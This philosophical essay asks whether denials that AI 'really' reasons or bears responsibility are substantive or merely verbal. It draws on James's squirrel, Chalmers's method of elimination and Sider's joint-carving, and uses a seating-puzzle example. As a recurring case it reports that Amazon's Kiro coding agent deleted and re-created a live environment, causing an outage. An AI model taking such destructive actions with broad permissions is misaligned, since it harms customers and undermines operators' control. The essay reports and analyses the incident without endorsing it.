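# Whether denying that AI systems really reason or bear responsibility is a substantive claim or a verbal move

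## What is denied when people say that AI does not really reason or bear responsibility

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and they can now write essays, proofs and working software. People who agree about what these programs do still disagree about whether the programs "really" reason or understand, and about whether a program can be responsible for anything. Such a dispute is substantive if it remains when the parties agree on what the words mean, for example because one side expects the machine to do or contain something that the other does not. It is verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means, as when two people agree on every fact about a machine but differ on whether to call what it does "reasoning". The sentence "AI doesn't really reason" can belong to either kind of dispute, and it is often hard to tell which.

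Psychologists use a story to test whether children can keep track of what other people believe. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a child who follows the story should say that this person expects chocolate. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, could pass tests of this kind. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the model still answered as though the label would fool the person. Ullman concluded that such models probably did not have "Theory-of-Mind", the psychologists' name for the ability to track mental states. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that Pi and colleagues examined the errors models make on Ullman's altered stories and traced many of them to missing knowledge about the world, because a system that has learned only from text has never looked through a plastic bag. When Pi and colleagues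 spelled out what a transparent bag implies, many of the errors went away. The disagreement is about whether the wrong answers show an absence of reasoning about beliefs or reasoning about beliefs with a premise missing.

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that helps customers track their spending went down in one region, and a dispute about blame followed. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's engineers had let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that no person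 had. Part of the dispute is factual. GeekWire noted that the Financial Times counted at least two outages, while Amazon acknowledged one. But Amazon and Gizmodo disagree about where the fault lies, and not obviously about what happened that December, when someone gave a tool wider permissions than it should have had and the tool used them.

### What the programs do

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model takes a run of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", it would probably give "be" the highest probability. To write a passage, the program adds a likely token to the end of the text, then computes the probabilities again from the longer text.

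The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which nobody sets by hand. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in a body of text, often trillions of words from books, websites and computer code. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the resulting model as good at continuing text and bad at following instructions. Developers then train the model further, on sample conversations and on answers that human raters have ranked, until it behaves like an assistant.

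Many recent models get further training to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This improves results on tasks that involve logic. Developers call such systems reasoning models. Keller and Eisenmann put the verb "reason" in quotation marks when they describe these models.

An agent is a language model with tools attached. The model predicts text, and some of that text takes the form of commands. An ordinary program runs those commands, which might search the web, edit a file or take down a cloud service by deleting a server. The program then adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there.

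Nobody in these disputes needs to deny any of this, and it settles less than people often suppose. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy when people go straight from "its makers trained it to predict the next token" to "all it does is predict tokens, so it can't reason". They point out that later training shapes the model for other purposes, and that in any case the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. Their objection means the denier needs a further argument, but it is not evidence that the models do reason.

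### The man and the squirrel

The standard example of a dispute about a word comes from the American philosopher William James. In his lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), he describes a camping party arguing about a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man on the other side runs round the tree to catch sight of it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. Nobody in the party was wrong about where the man or the squirrel was at any moment, but they were evenly split over whether the man goes round the squirrel as well as the tree. James told them that it depends on what they meant by "going round". The man does go round the squirrel if that means being to the north of it, then to the east, the south and the west. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, because the squirrel always keeps its belly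 towards him.

One or two of the campers called this hairsplitting and said they meant plain English "round". People who argue about AI make the same complaint when they insist they mean "reasoning" in the ordinary sense. But the ordinary sense may never have been settled. Until recently, anyone who could talk a problem through in fluent English also had a body, a childhood and feelings, so nobody needed to decide which of these the word "reasoning" required.

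James drew a general test from the story: a dispute is idle if it would make no practical difference which side was right. Alan Turing did something similar in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation. The dispute about the transparent bag passes James's test. If the models had nothing that kept track of beliefs, a reminder that people can see through transparent bags should have helped little, but it helped a good deal. A sceptic can reply that the reminder half gives the answer away, but an experimenter could check that too. Amazon's case is more mixed. The remark that any tool *could* have caused the fault is about possibility. But how often agents delete things that a human engineer with the same permissions would have left alone is a question of fact, and the answer would help decide whether to repair the permissions or the agent.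 If Amazon and its critics agreed on that answer and still argued about the word "blame", their dispute would be much closer to the campers'.

Disputes over the same sentence can be factual in one case and verbal in another. Suppose two campers agree that a man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. If they argue over "the man goes round the squirrel", their dispute is about the animal. The philosopher David Chalmers uses this variation in *Verbal Disputes* to show that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it and what they already agree about, as well as on the words. Similarly, a dispute over "The model didn't reason" might be factual between two engineers who expect different test results, but verbal between two philosophers who accept the same results.

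### Six things the denial can mean

Take a simple case. A model receives a school algebra problem, writes out four correct steps and gives the right answer. Someone looks at the page and says that it did not really reason. She could mean any of these:

1. The system will fail at certain tasks that a reasoner would manage.
2. The process inside it is of the wrong kind, however good the answers.
3. It has no experience. There is nothing it is like to be the system.
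4. It lacks a social or moral standing that reasoners have.
5. The word does not apply to such a system, by definition.
6. The word ought not to be applied to it, because of what happens when people do so.

Someone who denies that a model really reasons may expect it to fail, and anyone can check this by changing the numbers in a problem or adding an irrelevant sentence and seeing whether the model still gets it right. Millière and Buckner describe such a sceptic, who holds that models do well on problems similar to their training examples but are unreliable on others, and they accept that trivial changes of wording can make performance collapse. The equivalent claim about responsibility would be that an agent that has deleted a server will do it again whatever anyone tells it.

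If someone denies that AI reasons because of how it produces its answers, more right answers won't refute them. A machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981 shows why. It holds a conversation by looking up each remark in a gigantic table of all possible exchanges. Its replies would be sensible, but few people would say that it had thought about them. Language models are not literally like this. They produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, as Millière and Buckner point out, and they can memorise only so much. But to answer the objection, researchers have to look inside the model or design experiments that rule out shortcuts. In the Kiro case, the parallel claim would be that nothing in the agent considered the harm to customers before the command went out.

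The denial may be about conscious experience, which is harder to check. Someone can accept that a model gets its algebra right by a sound method and still hold that it has no experience of understanding the steps. That is a claim about the system, and it is true or false even if nobody knows how to find out. Applied to blame, the claim is that a program cannot feel guilt or mind being punished.

Whether an AI has standing depends on other people as much as on the machine. Amazon can fire an engineer who deletes a server, and her colleagues can demand an explanation, but Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, has no job to lose. The claim that an AI lacks standing could be true this year and false after a change in the law, even if the software stayed the same. Someone who says that AI doesn't reason because it lacks standing probably thinks that a reasoner has to commit to her conclusions so that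 others can hold her to them.

Other denials depend only on what a word means. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, although he agrees with the naturalist Linnaeus that it has lungs and warm blood. Chalmers uses this example to show that two people can agree on the biology and disagree about what to call a fish. Someone who says that only living things reason, because that is what "reason" means, is making the same kind of claim. She may be right about English, but her claim doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a model's algebra. More often, a denial combines a definition with a factual claim, as in "reasoning means conscious thought, and the model isn't conscious". An opponent can reject either part, so the two of them should first work out which part they disagree about.

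Other deniers think that people *ought* not to use the word. Chalmers gives "torture" and "terrorism" as examples. A philosopher can easily distinguish two senses of "torture", but whether a community counts an act as torture may greatly change its attitude to that act. Similarly, someone might object to "reasoning" because it leads users to trust a machine too much, or to "the AI did it" because the phrase lets a company avoid blame. The evidence relevant to both objections is about users and companies rather than the AI system.

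People often slide from one of these claims to another without noticing. Someone predicts that models will fail at a certain puzzle, and when a newer model solves it, she says that solving it was never real reasoning. She may have a good point about process, and may have had it all along, but it is a different claim from her prediction and needs different evidence. If she changes her claim after every success until she is only defending a definition of reasoning, her denial is no longer about the machine.

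### What "really" adds

The list omits the word "really", which deniers usually include. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who studied the details of ordinary speech, discussed the related word "real" in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). He thought that "real" gets its sense from what it excludes. Calling something a real duck rules out its being a decoy, a toy or a picture, and a hearer who doesn't know which of these the speaker has in mind doesn't know quite how to take the remark. Austin called "real" a trouser-word, after the old expression about who wears the trousers in a marriage, because the negative notion is the dominant one. *Austin & 'Reality'* (Bynoe, 2023) gives the example of real milk, which might be contrasted with soy milk, semi-skimmed milk or a mirage, and nobody could say which without knowing the context.

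By this standard, "not real reasoning" is incomplete until the speaker says what "real" is opposed to. In 2025 the Computer History Museum held a debate on chatbots between the linguist Emily Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. The museum's write-up, *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), opens by asking whether chatbots really understand or are just "a mass of data and calculations that simulates true understanding". This question combines two contrasts. Simulation is at least a candidate for the opposite of understanding, but being a mass of calculations is not, because the two sides disagree about whether a mass of calculations could understand anything.

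Jonathan Bennett (1966), in *'Real'*, thought Austin was wrong about the word. He argued that, in the uses that matter here, the test for being a real duck is simply the test for being a duck. Speakers have various reasons for adding "real", but those reasons don't affect whether the sentence is true. He is probably right about ducks. People agree closely enough on what a duck is that a hearer can check the claim without knowing what the speaker wanted to exclude. There is no such agreement about reasoning; Millière and Buckner note that writers in different disciplines use the term differently. So someone who denies that AI really reasons has to explain what "really" is meant to exclude, if Austin is right, or what the test for reasoning is, if Bennett is.

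She might refuse both requests. The metaphysician Kit Fine holds, against Austin, that "real" has a single meaning for philosophers and that people grasp it intuitively, as Bynoe explains. Fine was discussing the reality of tables and numbers, but she could say the same about real reasoning. That reply would do little to persuade an opponent who claims the same intuitive grasp and reaches the opposite verdict.

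Bennett also noticed that "real" and "really" are used differently. A goose that looks like a duck is not *really* a duck, but hardly anyone would say that it is not a *real* duck. So "It doesn't really reason" probably means that something looked like reasoning but was something else, and it is fair to ask what that was.

His classification of the uses of "real" helps with the remaining cases. Sometimes the word is praise. Someone who says "now this is real coffee" implies that the canteen's coffee is bad, though still coffee, and a mathematician who says that a clumsy proof isn't real reasoning may only be criticizing its quality. Sometimes "real" rules out a shorthand use of a word. People call a stuffed dog "a dog" when everyone knows that it is stuffed, and "reasoning model" may be a similar shorthand for a model that writes text laid out like reasoning. If so, asking whether such a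 model really reasons is just asking for detail.

Sometimes a speaker says "real" because she thinks other people keep applying the word to things it doesn't fit. Bennett suggests that they may not know the facts, as when people don't know what is in tins labelled "chop suey", or that they may know the facts and use the word loosely, like people who call any mishap a tragedy. Someone who says that chatbots don't really reason could be accusing her opponents of either mistake. In the first case she should show them what chatbots actually do, and in the second she needs to explain why they should prefer her stricter sense of the word.

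## How to tell a disagreement about facts from one about words

Asking two people what they mean is an unreliable way to find out whether they disagree about the facts or about a word, because most people can't define the words they use and often get it wrong when they try. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for telling verbal disputes from substantive ones, but the simpler criteria fail on fairly ordinary cases.

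### Four criteria

Under the simplest criterion, a dispute is verbal if replacing the disputed term with each side's definition produces different sentences, and both sides agree about which of those sentences are true. James's campers meet this criterion, since they could agree that the man went round the squirrel in one sense and not in the other. Chalmers accepts that disputes like this are generally verbal, but points out that many verbal disputes don't fit the pattern because nobody involved has a definition. Ishmael and Linnaeus could disagree about whether a whale is a fish without either of them being able to define "fish".

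Another proposal replaces definitions with propositions, the claims that sentences express, so nobody has to define anything. A dispute is verbal if the same sentence expresses one proposition when one speaker asserts it and a different one when the other denies it, and both agree that the first proposition is true and the second is false. Chalmers gives a counterexample by adding a detail to the squirrel story. Suppose that both campers mean by "go round" whatever English speakers in general mean by it, and that English speakers in general have settled on one meaning. Then one camper asserts the same proposition that the other denies, and one of them is wrong. But their dispute still seems verbal, because they agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, and a good dictionary would end the argument.

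Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes a case from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Guido, a native German speaker, thinks that the English word "billion" means the same as the German "Billion", which is a million million. An American tells him that more than seven billion people live on earth, and Guido replies that there are far fewer. Both are speaking English, so what Guido says is false, but they don't disagree about how many people there are. Similarly, a dispute about whether machines reason in the ordinary sense of the word can be verbal even if one side is right about the ordinary sense.

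Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, avoids the problem by imagining whole communities. Someone he knows claims that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. Hirsch imagines a community as much like the actual one as possible, except that everybody in it talks as she does. It is far more sensible to suppose that "cup" in their language covers glasses, and that they speak the truth, than to suppose that they look at glasses in good light and get it wrong every time. The dispute is verbal because each side, Hirsch included, would be right in a community that spoke as it does. The only remaining question is which community speaks ordinary English. The same test gives the same result in Guido's case.

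The visitor is relying on the principle of charity, which says that, other things being equal, an interpreter should take people to mean something that makes their widely shared statements true, or at least reasonable. Hirsch thinks this principle doesn't make every dispute verbal, because an interpreter also has to consider what people would say when confronted with new evidence. He calls this "charity to retraction". A friend of his, for example, believes that a ball thrown into the air comes down much faster than it went up. A community of people who said this would be ignorant of physics. It would be silly to credit them with a private meaning for "faster", because a few experiments would make them take the claim back. Hirsch thinks that most disputes are substantive, and that nobody knows how to interpret both sides of an argument about extraterrestrial life so that both are right.

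Suppose everyone in a town says that language models don't reason. If watching a model solve a few unfamiliar puzzles would change their minds, they have a theory about language models, and it may be false. If they already know that models can solve such puzzles and nothing else would change their minds, a visiting linguist would probably conclude that the townspeople use "reason" only for living things.

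Chalmers doubts that Hirsch's test covers every case. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false, believed it, and did nothing wrong. One of them says that Sue lied, because he thinks any false statement is a lie. He would take this back if he reflected a little on what lying is. His own concept of lying was the normal one all along and he had misdescribed it, so he wouldn't be deferring to anyone else's usage. Even in a community where everyone talked as he does, "lie" would therefore keep its normal meaning, and it would still be false to say that Sue lied. By Hirsch's test the dispute appears to be substantive, although the two people agree about everything Sue did.

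On Chalmers's simpler account, a dispute is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression and the dispute arises "wholly in virtue of" that disagreement. The disagreement over meaning has to explain the dispute, not merely cause it. If two colleagues fall out over the meaning of a word and then contradict each other about everything out of spite, their later quarrels aren't verbal. The word "wholly" leaves room for partly verbal disputes, which arise partly from a difference over a word and partly from a difference over the facts. People can also agree on a word's meaning but disagree about what it applies to. Two people who argued over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer could agree on what a murderer is.

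A camper might still insist that his dispute was about the nature of going round, and so was never verbal. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a revised version of the paper, Chalmers suggests that anyone who feels this way can call such disputes "schmerbal" instead, though the new name makes them no less pointless.

### Objections to these criteria

Chalmers's definition works best if everyone who uses a word has beliefs, perhaps tacit ones, about its meaning. Cohnitz thinks not everyone does, because young children use words competently before they have the concepts such beliefs require. He also doubts that the definition fits Guido. What Guido's word means depends on other English speakers, and on many views so does what he believes. If someone asks him what "seven billion people" means, he can correctly reply that it means seven billion people, so it is unclear what false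 belief about meaning he has.

Chalmers offers a rougher test that avoids some of this trouble: if the parties agreed on what the word meant, would they, being reasonable, agree on the sentence? Cohnitz prefers this version. He recommends finding out what a word means to someone by looking at how she would apply it to real and imagined cases after careful thought. That seems like good advice for arguments about AI. It is more useful to ask a sceptic whether a pocket calculator reasons, or a crow that bends a wire into a hook, or a student who has memorised a proof, than to ask her for a definition.

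Carrie Jenkins, another philosopher, adds a requirement that the dispute be sincere. People playing devil's advocate and actors performing a quarrel aren't having a verbal dispute, even if they would agree about everything once they stopped. On her account, the parties to a merely verbal dispute only appear to disagree about its subject matter, because they use some piece of language differently. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, objects that she gives no way of identifying the subject matter. He describes two people discussing American elections at opposite ends of a long table in a pub. Aidan says that Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote. Evan overhears and corrects him, saying it was 69.8%. Aidan means the Alaskan primary and Evan means the Hawaiian one, so both figures are right, and neither person has misunderstood any English word.

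Miller's remedy is the idea of common ground, which is whatever everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes and takes the others to accept too. Aidan and Evan both accept both figures, but neither notices that the other is only stating something they already share. Balcerak Jackson, as Miller reports him, traces verbal disputes to the lack of a question that both parties agree they are trying to answer. If that is what went wrong in the pub, the questions themselves can still be factual, as the question of how Sanders did in Alaska is. Similarly, two people who turn out to have been talking past each other about machine "reasoning" may have been asking two good questions, so their confusion doesn't show that there is nothing to find out, though people sometimes conclude that it does.

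*The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, a thesis from the University of St Andrews, separates "talking past each other" from "not really disagreeing" and argues that either can occur without the other. This would explain why no single criterion for verbal disputes has satisfied everyone. Someone who says that a model doesn't reason, meaning that it has no experience, may be talking past an engineer who takes this as a prediction that the model will fail. The two might also really disagree about whether the model has experience. The thesis also argues that the philosophers' dispute about verbal disputes is verbal in both senses.

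### Arguing without the word

People can find out whether a dispute is verbal without a perfect definition of "verbal dispute". Chalmers recommends the method of elimination, in which the parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. This new disagreement must be part of the original dispute and must not itself be verbal. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was at least partly substantive, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was verbal, unless the disputed word expresses a very basic concept.

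Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, recommended much the same thing in his 2008 essay *Taboo Your Words*, named after the party game in which players must describe a word without saying it. If two people are arguing over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest, they should try again without the word "sound". One will talk about vibrations in the air and the other about what somebody hears, and they'll probably find that they agree about both.

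Any two people disagree about something, so a disagreement that remains without the disputed word has to be part of the original one. Roughly, it is if settling it either way would settle the original dispute. People who argue about whether Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still argue about whether he stabbed his ex-wife, and the answer would decide the matter for most of them. If astronomers who argue about Pluto stop saying "planet", it is hard to find anything they still disagree about. They might disagree about whether astronomers should choose the terms most useful to science, but Chalmers excludes this kind of disagreement because it bears on Pluto only through the word "planet".

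When people disagree about what something is, they can use a version of the method that Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. He uses the example of free will. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if the past and the laws of nature determined everything they did, and incompatibilists deny this. Suppose a compatibilist says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and an incompatibilist says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom1 and the second freedom2. Then they look for something about freedom1 and freedom2 that they disagree about. If only one of them thinks moral responsibility requires freedom2, their disagreement is about more than a word. But if they agree that freedom1 gives people a weaker sort of responsibility, that freedom2 would be worth more if anyone had it,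 and on everything else they can think of to say about the two, they were only arguing about the word "freedom".

Whether a debate about free will is verbal depends on who is arguing. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson really disagree about moral responsibility. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about responsibility and differ only over the phrase "free will".

People tend to resist at this point, saying that they accept everything about freedom1 and freedom2 but still want to know which is really freedom. Chalmers doesn't see what remains to be known, apart from how people use the word. If a rich eccentric offered a prize to be paid only if the man goes round the squirrel, the question would matter a great deal to the campers, but they could settle it by studying English. A dispute about the exact position of a particle would normally be just as pointless,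 but if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on that position, studying English wouldn't help.

### When the words run out

A language could have "good" as its only moral word. If two of its speakers disagree about whether an act is good and then agree not to use the word, they can no longer say what they disagree about. It would be strange to conclude that their moral disagreement was only about a word.

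Chalmers thinks this happens in English too, with a few concepts. If two people disputing whether mice are conscious stop using the word "conscious", they can argue over whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but that is the same idea in other words. They might agree about everything in the mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree, and he thinks their disagreement could be substantive. He calls concepts like this bedrock. "Ought" is another candidate, and some people would add the concept of moral responsibility. "Car" is not a bedrock concept, because two people who agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine and purpose but not about whether it is a car are arguing about the word.

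Charitable interpretation can also mislead when a concept is bedrock. If one thoughtful, well-informed community says that only humans are conscious and another says that flies are too, a charitable interpreter would conclude that they mean different things by "conscious". But if consciousness is a bedrock concept, they may mean the same thing, in which case at least one is badly wrong about flies.

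Nobody can reliably tell which concepts are bedrock. Daniel Dennett argued that once people know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. Chalmers thinks a real question remains. When two people agree about everything a language model does but disagree about whether it has experiences, their dispute is substantive if Chalmers is right and empty if Dennett is.

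Cohnitz thinks that Chalmers is too lenient with philosophers, since philosophical disputes nearly always involve basic concepts. In an example he takes from Chalmers, humans look at two apples on a table and count two objects, while Martians count three because they include the pair. Suppose that each species has its own primitive concept of existence and can't acquire the other's. Then no amount of new vocabulary would end their argument, even though they would only be talking past each other. Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. If he is right, two people who have reduced their dispute to the word "conscious" may still not share a concept, and they would have no easy way of finding out.

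"Reasoning" is probably not a bedrock concept, because when people explain what is at stake in their arguments about machine reasoning, they soon turn to errors, mechanisms and experience.

### A seating puzzle

Anna and Ben are watching a language model solve a puzzle. Carla, Tom, Priya and Dina have to sit in a row of four chairs. Carla takes the leftmost chair, Tom has to sit next to her, and Priya refuses to sit next to Tom. The model writes that Tom must be in the second chair, so Priya can't be in the third and must be in the fourth, which leaves the third for Dina. The answer is right, but Anna says the model reasons and Ben says it doesn't.

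They agree to stop saying "reason", "think" and "infer", and they don't allow themselves "deduce" or "work out" either. Then they try out some sentences to see where they disagree:

1. If Priya refused to sit next to Dina instead of Tom, the model would report that no arrangement works.
2. While the model was producing its answer, something inside it kept track of Tom's being in the second chair, and the answer depended on this.
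3. There was something it was like for the model to solve the puzzle.
4. A wedding planner with two hundred guests could rely on the model's seating plan without checking it.

The altered puzzle is a good test because it looks almost the same as the original but has no solution. With Carla and Tom in the first two chairs, Priya and Dina have to sit side by side. Ben might expect the model to produce a confident seating plan anyway, because most such puzzles have an answer. If Anna expects it to notice the problem, they have found something to test. They should try many altered puzzles, since one correct answer could be luck. They should also ask each other what they would conclude from the results. If Ben would accept that the model reasons if it passed, and Anna would give up her claim if it failed, their dispute is substantive and they can settle it with the test.

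Perhaps Ben expects the model to pass. He may suspect that the written steps don't show how the model got its answer, and that the answer didn't depend on Tom's chair. That disagreement is about the second sentence, and it is also substantive. Settling it would require altering whatever inside the model represents Tom's position and checking whether the model then places Priya somewhere else.

If Anna and Ben disagree only about the third sentence, Ben can say that the model has no experience of solving anything and Anna can say that it does, but probably neither can put the point in more basic terms. Whether they still have a substantive dispute depends on whether Dennett was right about consciousness.

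Differences in trust are harder to classify. If Anna would give the model's seating plan to the wedding planner and Ben wouldn't, they may expect different numbers of mistakes, which they could test with altered puzzles. But they could agree that it makes one mistake in every fifty plans and disagree about whether that is good enough for a wedding. That is a real disagreement about how much a seating mistake matters. It has no obvious bearing on whether the model reasons, unless one of them thinks that being worth relying on is part of reasoning.

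Suppose Ben expects the model to fail the altered puzzles, and also wouldn't say that anything without experience reasons. Anna expects it to pass and doesn't care about experience. The model passes. Ben admits his prediction was wrong but still says the model doesn't reason. His position is consistent, though it may look evasive, because the dispute was partly verbal from the start and the puzzles could settle only the factual part. The warning sign was that repeated failures would have changed Anna's mind, while no number of successes would have changed Ben's.

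Finally, suppose Anna and Ben agree that the model will pass, that its answer depended on the steps, that it has no conscious experience, and that the wedding planner should check the plan. Anna still says that it reasons, and Ben still says that it doesn't. They can try replacing the word with two subscripted ones. To reason1 is to get from the rules of a puzzle to an answer that follows from them, by steps on which the answer depends. To reason2 is to do this while being conscious of the steps. They agree that the model reasons1 and doesn't reason2. They might still disagree about whether a solver has to reason2 to deserve any credit for the solution, as only Ben may think, and then they can argue about credit. If they agree about that too, their dispute was verbal. Ben may reply that people ought to keep the word for conscious thinkers, because wedding planners who hear that a model reasons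 will stop checking its plans. Philosophers call this kind of argument, over how people should use a word, metalinguistic negotiation.

These conclusions about Anna and Ben don't necessarily apply to other people. Ben's sister might say the same words as Ben but use "reason" as Anna does and expect the model to fail. Her dispute with Anna would then be substantive. Chalmers notes that agreement can be verbal too. If a friend tells Anna, "Yes, it reasons," because he believes the model is conscious, they will seem to agree and miss their disagreement.

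### Whether the world favours one meaning

The method of elimination doesn't rank reasoning1 or reasoning2 above the other, so Anna and Ben can each use one. But perhaps one of them is a better concept, which would matter a good deal on Theodore Sider's account of substantive questions.

Sider (2017), in *Substantivity in Feminist Metaphysics*, starts from Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone first observes it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Sider thinks that "grue" is an objectively worse way to sort things than "green". On his view, some concepts carve reality at its joints, in Plato's phrase, and others are artificial. A question is substantive, roughly, if its answer doesn't depend on which of several equally good meanings people happened to choose for their words. Meanings are equally good only if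 they carve at the joints equally well and fit the job that the word does in people's thinking.

*Carving at the Joints*, a London Review of Books review of Sider's work, uses whether Snowdon is high enough to be a mountain as an example of a question that seems insubstantial. People could have set the minimum height for a mountain a little higher or lower and described Wales just as well. Similarly, whether Pluto is a planet depends on which reasonable meaning of "planet" astronomers pick. But whether any planet orbits the sun doesn't depend on their choice, because Jupiter is a planet on every candidate meaning. So a word that has borderline cases can still appear in substantive questions. For example, "A doorbell reasons" is presumably false on every reasonable meaning of "reasons", so nobody needs to settle the meaning before rejecting it.

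A question can also be substantive because one meaning is better than the others. Sider allows that concepts from economics, psychology or social theory, not just physics, can carve reality at its joints if they help explain things, even when the things they pick out are physically very different. He gives the example of the distinction between gender and sex. If Sally Haslanger is right that we need this distinction to explain certain kinds of oppression, then a way of talking that merged the two would miss something about the world.

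Sider's proposal can be applied to machine reasoning, though he doesn't discuss it there. Suppose reasoning1 turned out to explain why some people, some crows and some programs can cope with unfamiliar puzzles, and adding consciousness to the concept explained nothing further. Then reasoning1 would be the better candidate, and Ben's preference for reasoning2 would be a little like a preference for "grue". The facts might favour Ben instead if conscious attention turned out to keep human reasoning coherent through long problems, while models solved the same problems with unrelated tricks that only look alike from outside. Or several concepts might be equally useful in different sciences, and then "Does it reason?" would be like the question about Snowdon wherever the answer depended on which concept was used.

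One reason to be cautious about this is that Goodman himself denied that reality has joints. Another is that people use the word "reason" not only to explain who solves puzzles but also to decide whom to argue with and whom to hold to a promise, and a meaning that suits a psychologist may not suit those other uses. Chalmers would expect most philosophical words to be linked to several useful concepts, each suited to a different role. He would also say that the discovery about crows and programs would be just as interesting if nobody had called the thing "reasoning".

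### Three practical checks

Most arguments about AI don't use subscripts to separate the senses of a word. Three quick checks can help show whether a denial is about facts or words, though all of them can mislead.

**Does the denial predict anything?** If Ben says that the model doesn't reason, Anna can ask what he expects it to get wrong. Someone who would withdraw a claim in the face of evidence is making a claim about the world, as Hirsch's example of the ball illustrates. It helps to write the prediction down and check that the other side predicts something different. If Anna also expects the model to fail on large weddings, they can't use its failure there to decide who was right.

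But a claim can be substantive even if it predicts nothing that anyone will observe. Chalmers mentions a dispute about whether the number of odd digits in the first 10^100 digits of pi is odd or even. Nobody will count that many digits, but the dispute isn't about words. A denial that a model has experiences may be like this. If Ben can't offer a prediction, Anna knows that puzzles won't settle their argument, but she should ask about mechanisms and experience before accusing him of quibbling.

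**Would the same standard apply to humans and animals?** Suppose Ben's evidence that the model doesn't reason is that it gave a seating plan for the impossible puzzle. Plenty of people in a hurry would do the same, and Ben would say that they had reasoned badly. He needs to explain to Anna why the mistake shows poor reasoning in a person but no reasoning at all in a program. If he says that reasoning requires putting the steps into words, he'll have to deny that crows reason, which he may not want to do.

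This check can catch an inconsistency, but it can't show which verdict to give up. Ben could decide that hurried people don't reason either. It can also be sensible to ask for different evidence while applying the same standard. A teacher who sets a new puzzle can take a right answer as good evidence that the student understood the rules, because she knows roughly what a student could have memorised. The same answer from a system trained on trillions of words is weaker evidence until somebody checks whether the puzzle was in that text. A model's wrong answer can also be weaker evidence than a child's, because it may result from how the model splits words into tokens.

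**Does the criterion change once the model meets it?** Dropping a criterion as soon as a model meets it is often called moving the goalposts. Sometimes it is evasion, and sometimes the sceptic has learned that the criterion was a poor test. Many people once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, and it couldn't do anything except play chess. It was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test, since Deep Blue plainly lacked the general intelligence that chess was supposed to indicate. A sceptic who drops a criterion should likewise be able to say what it was supposed to indicate and show that the model meets it without having that quality. She should also be willing to apply her new criterion to people, and to announce it before anyone runs the test. Her opponents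 can move the goalposts too, by deciding after each failure that the failed task had never required any reasoning.

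## The view that machine thought is a matter of deciding how to speak

Several well-known thinkers have held that there is no fact to discover about whether machines think. On their view, people could know everything about a machine and still have to choose whether to say that it thinks, much as English speakers can choose whether to say that a submarine swims. If they are right, people who deny that AI really reasons and people who contradict them are only stating preferences about a word.

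### Turing's poll

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" He thought it absurd to answer it by finding out how people normally use the words "machine" and "think", because a Gallup poll could then settle the matter. He replaced the question with one about a game rather than define the words himself. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

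In 1950, Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. He called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

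Turing's forecast is a little odd, because he refused to use a poll to answer whether machines can think and then predicted how one would come out. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* treats the forecast as his way of expressing the judgment that computers can think. He may have meant only that the phrase "thinking machine" would stop sounding strange once machines played the imitation game well. But he also predicted a change in educated opinion, which can be mistaken in a way that habits of speech can't.

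Turing took the subject of machine thought seriously, though he is sometimes read as dismissing it. The blog post *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013) says that the linguist Noam Chomsky read him this way in an interview, and argues that Turing obviously cared a great deal about thinking machines. Turing's paper supports the blog post. He wrote that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", because people would disagree about whether his game was a fair substitute, and he answered their objections at length. He also raised one himself: a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but do it so differently from a human that it lost the game. He called this objection very strong, which it could not be if the word "thinking" were meaningless.

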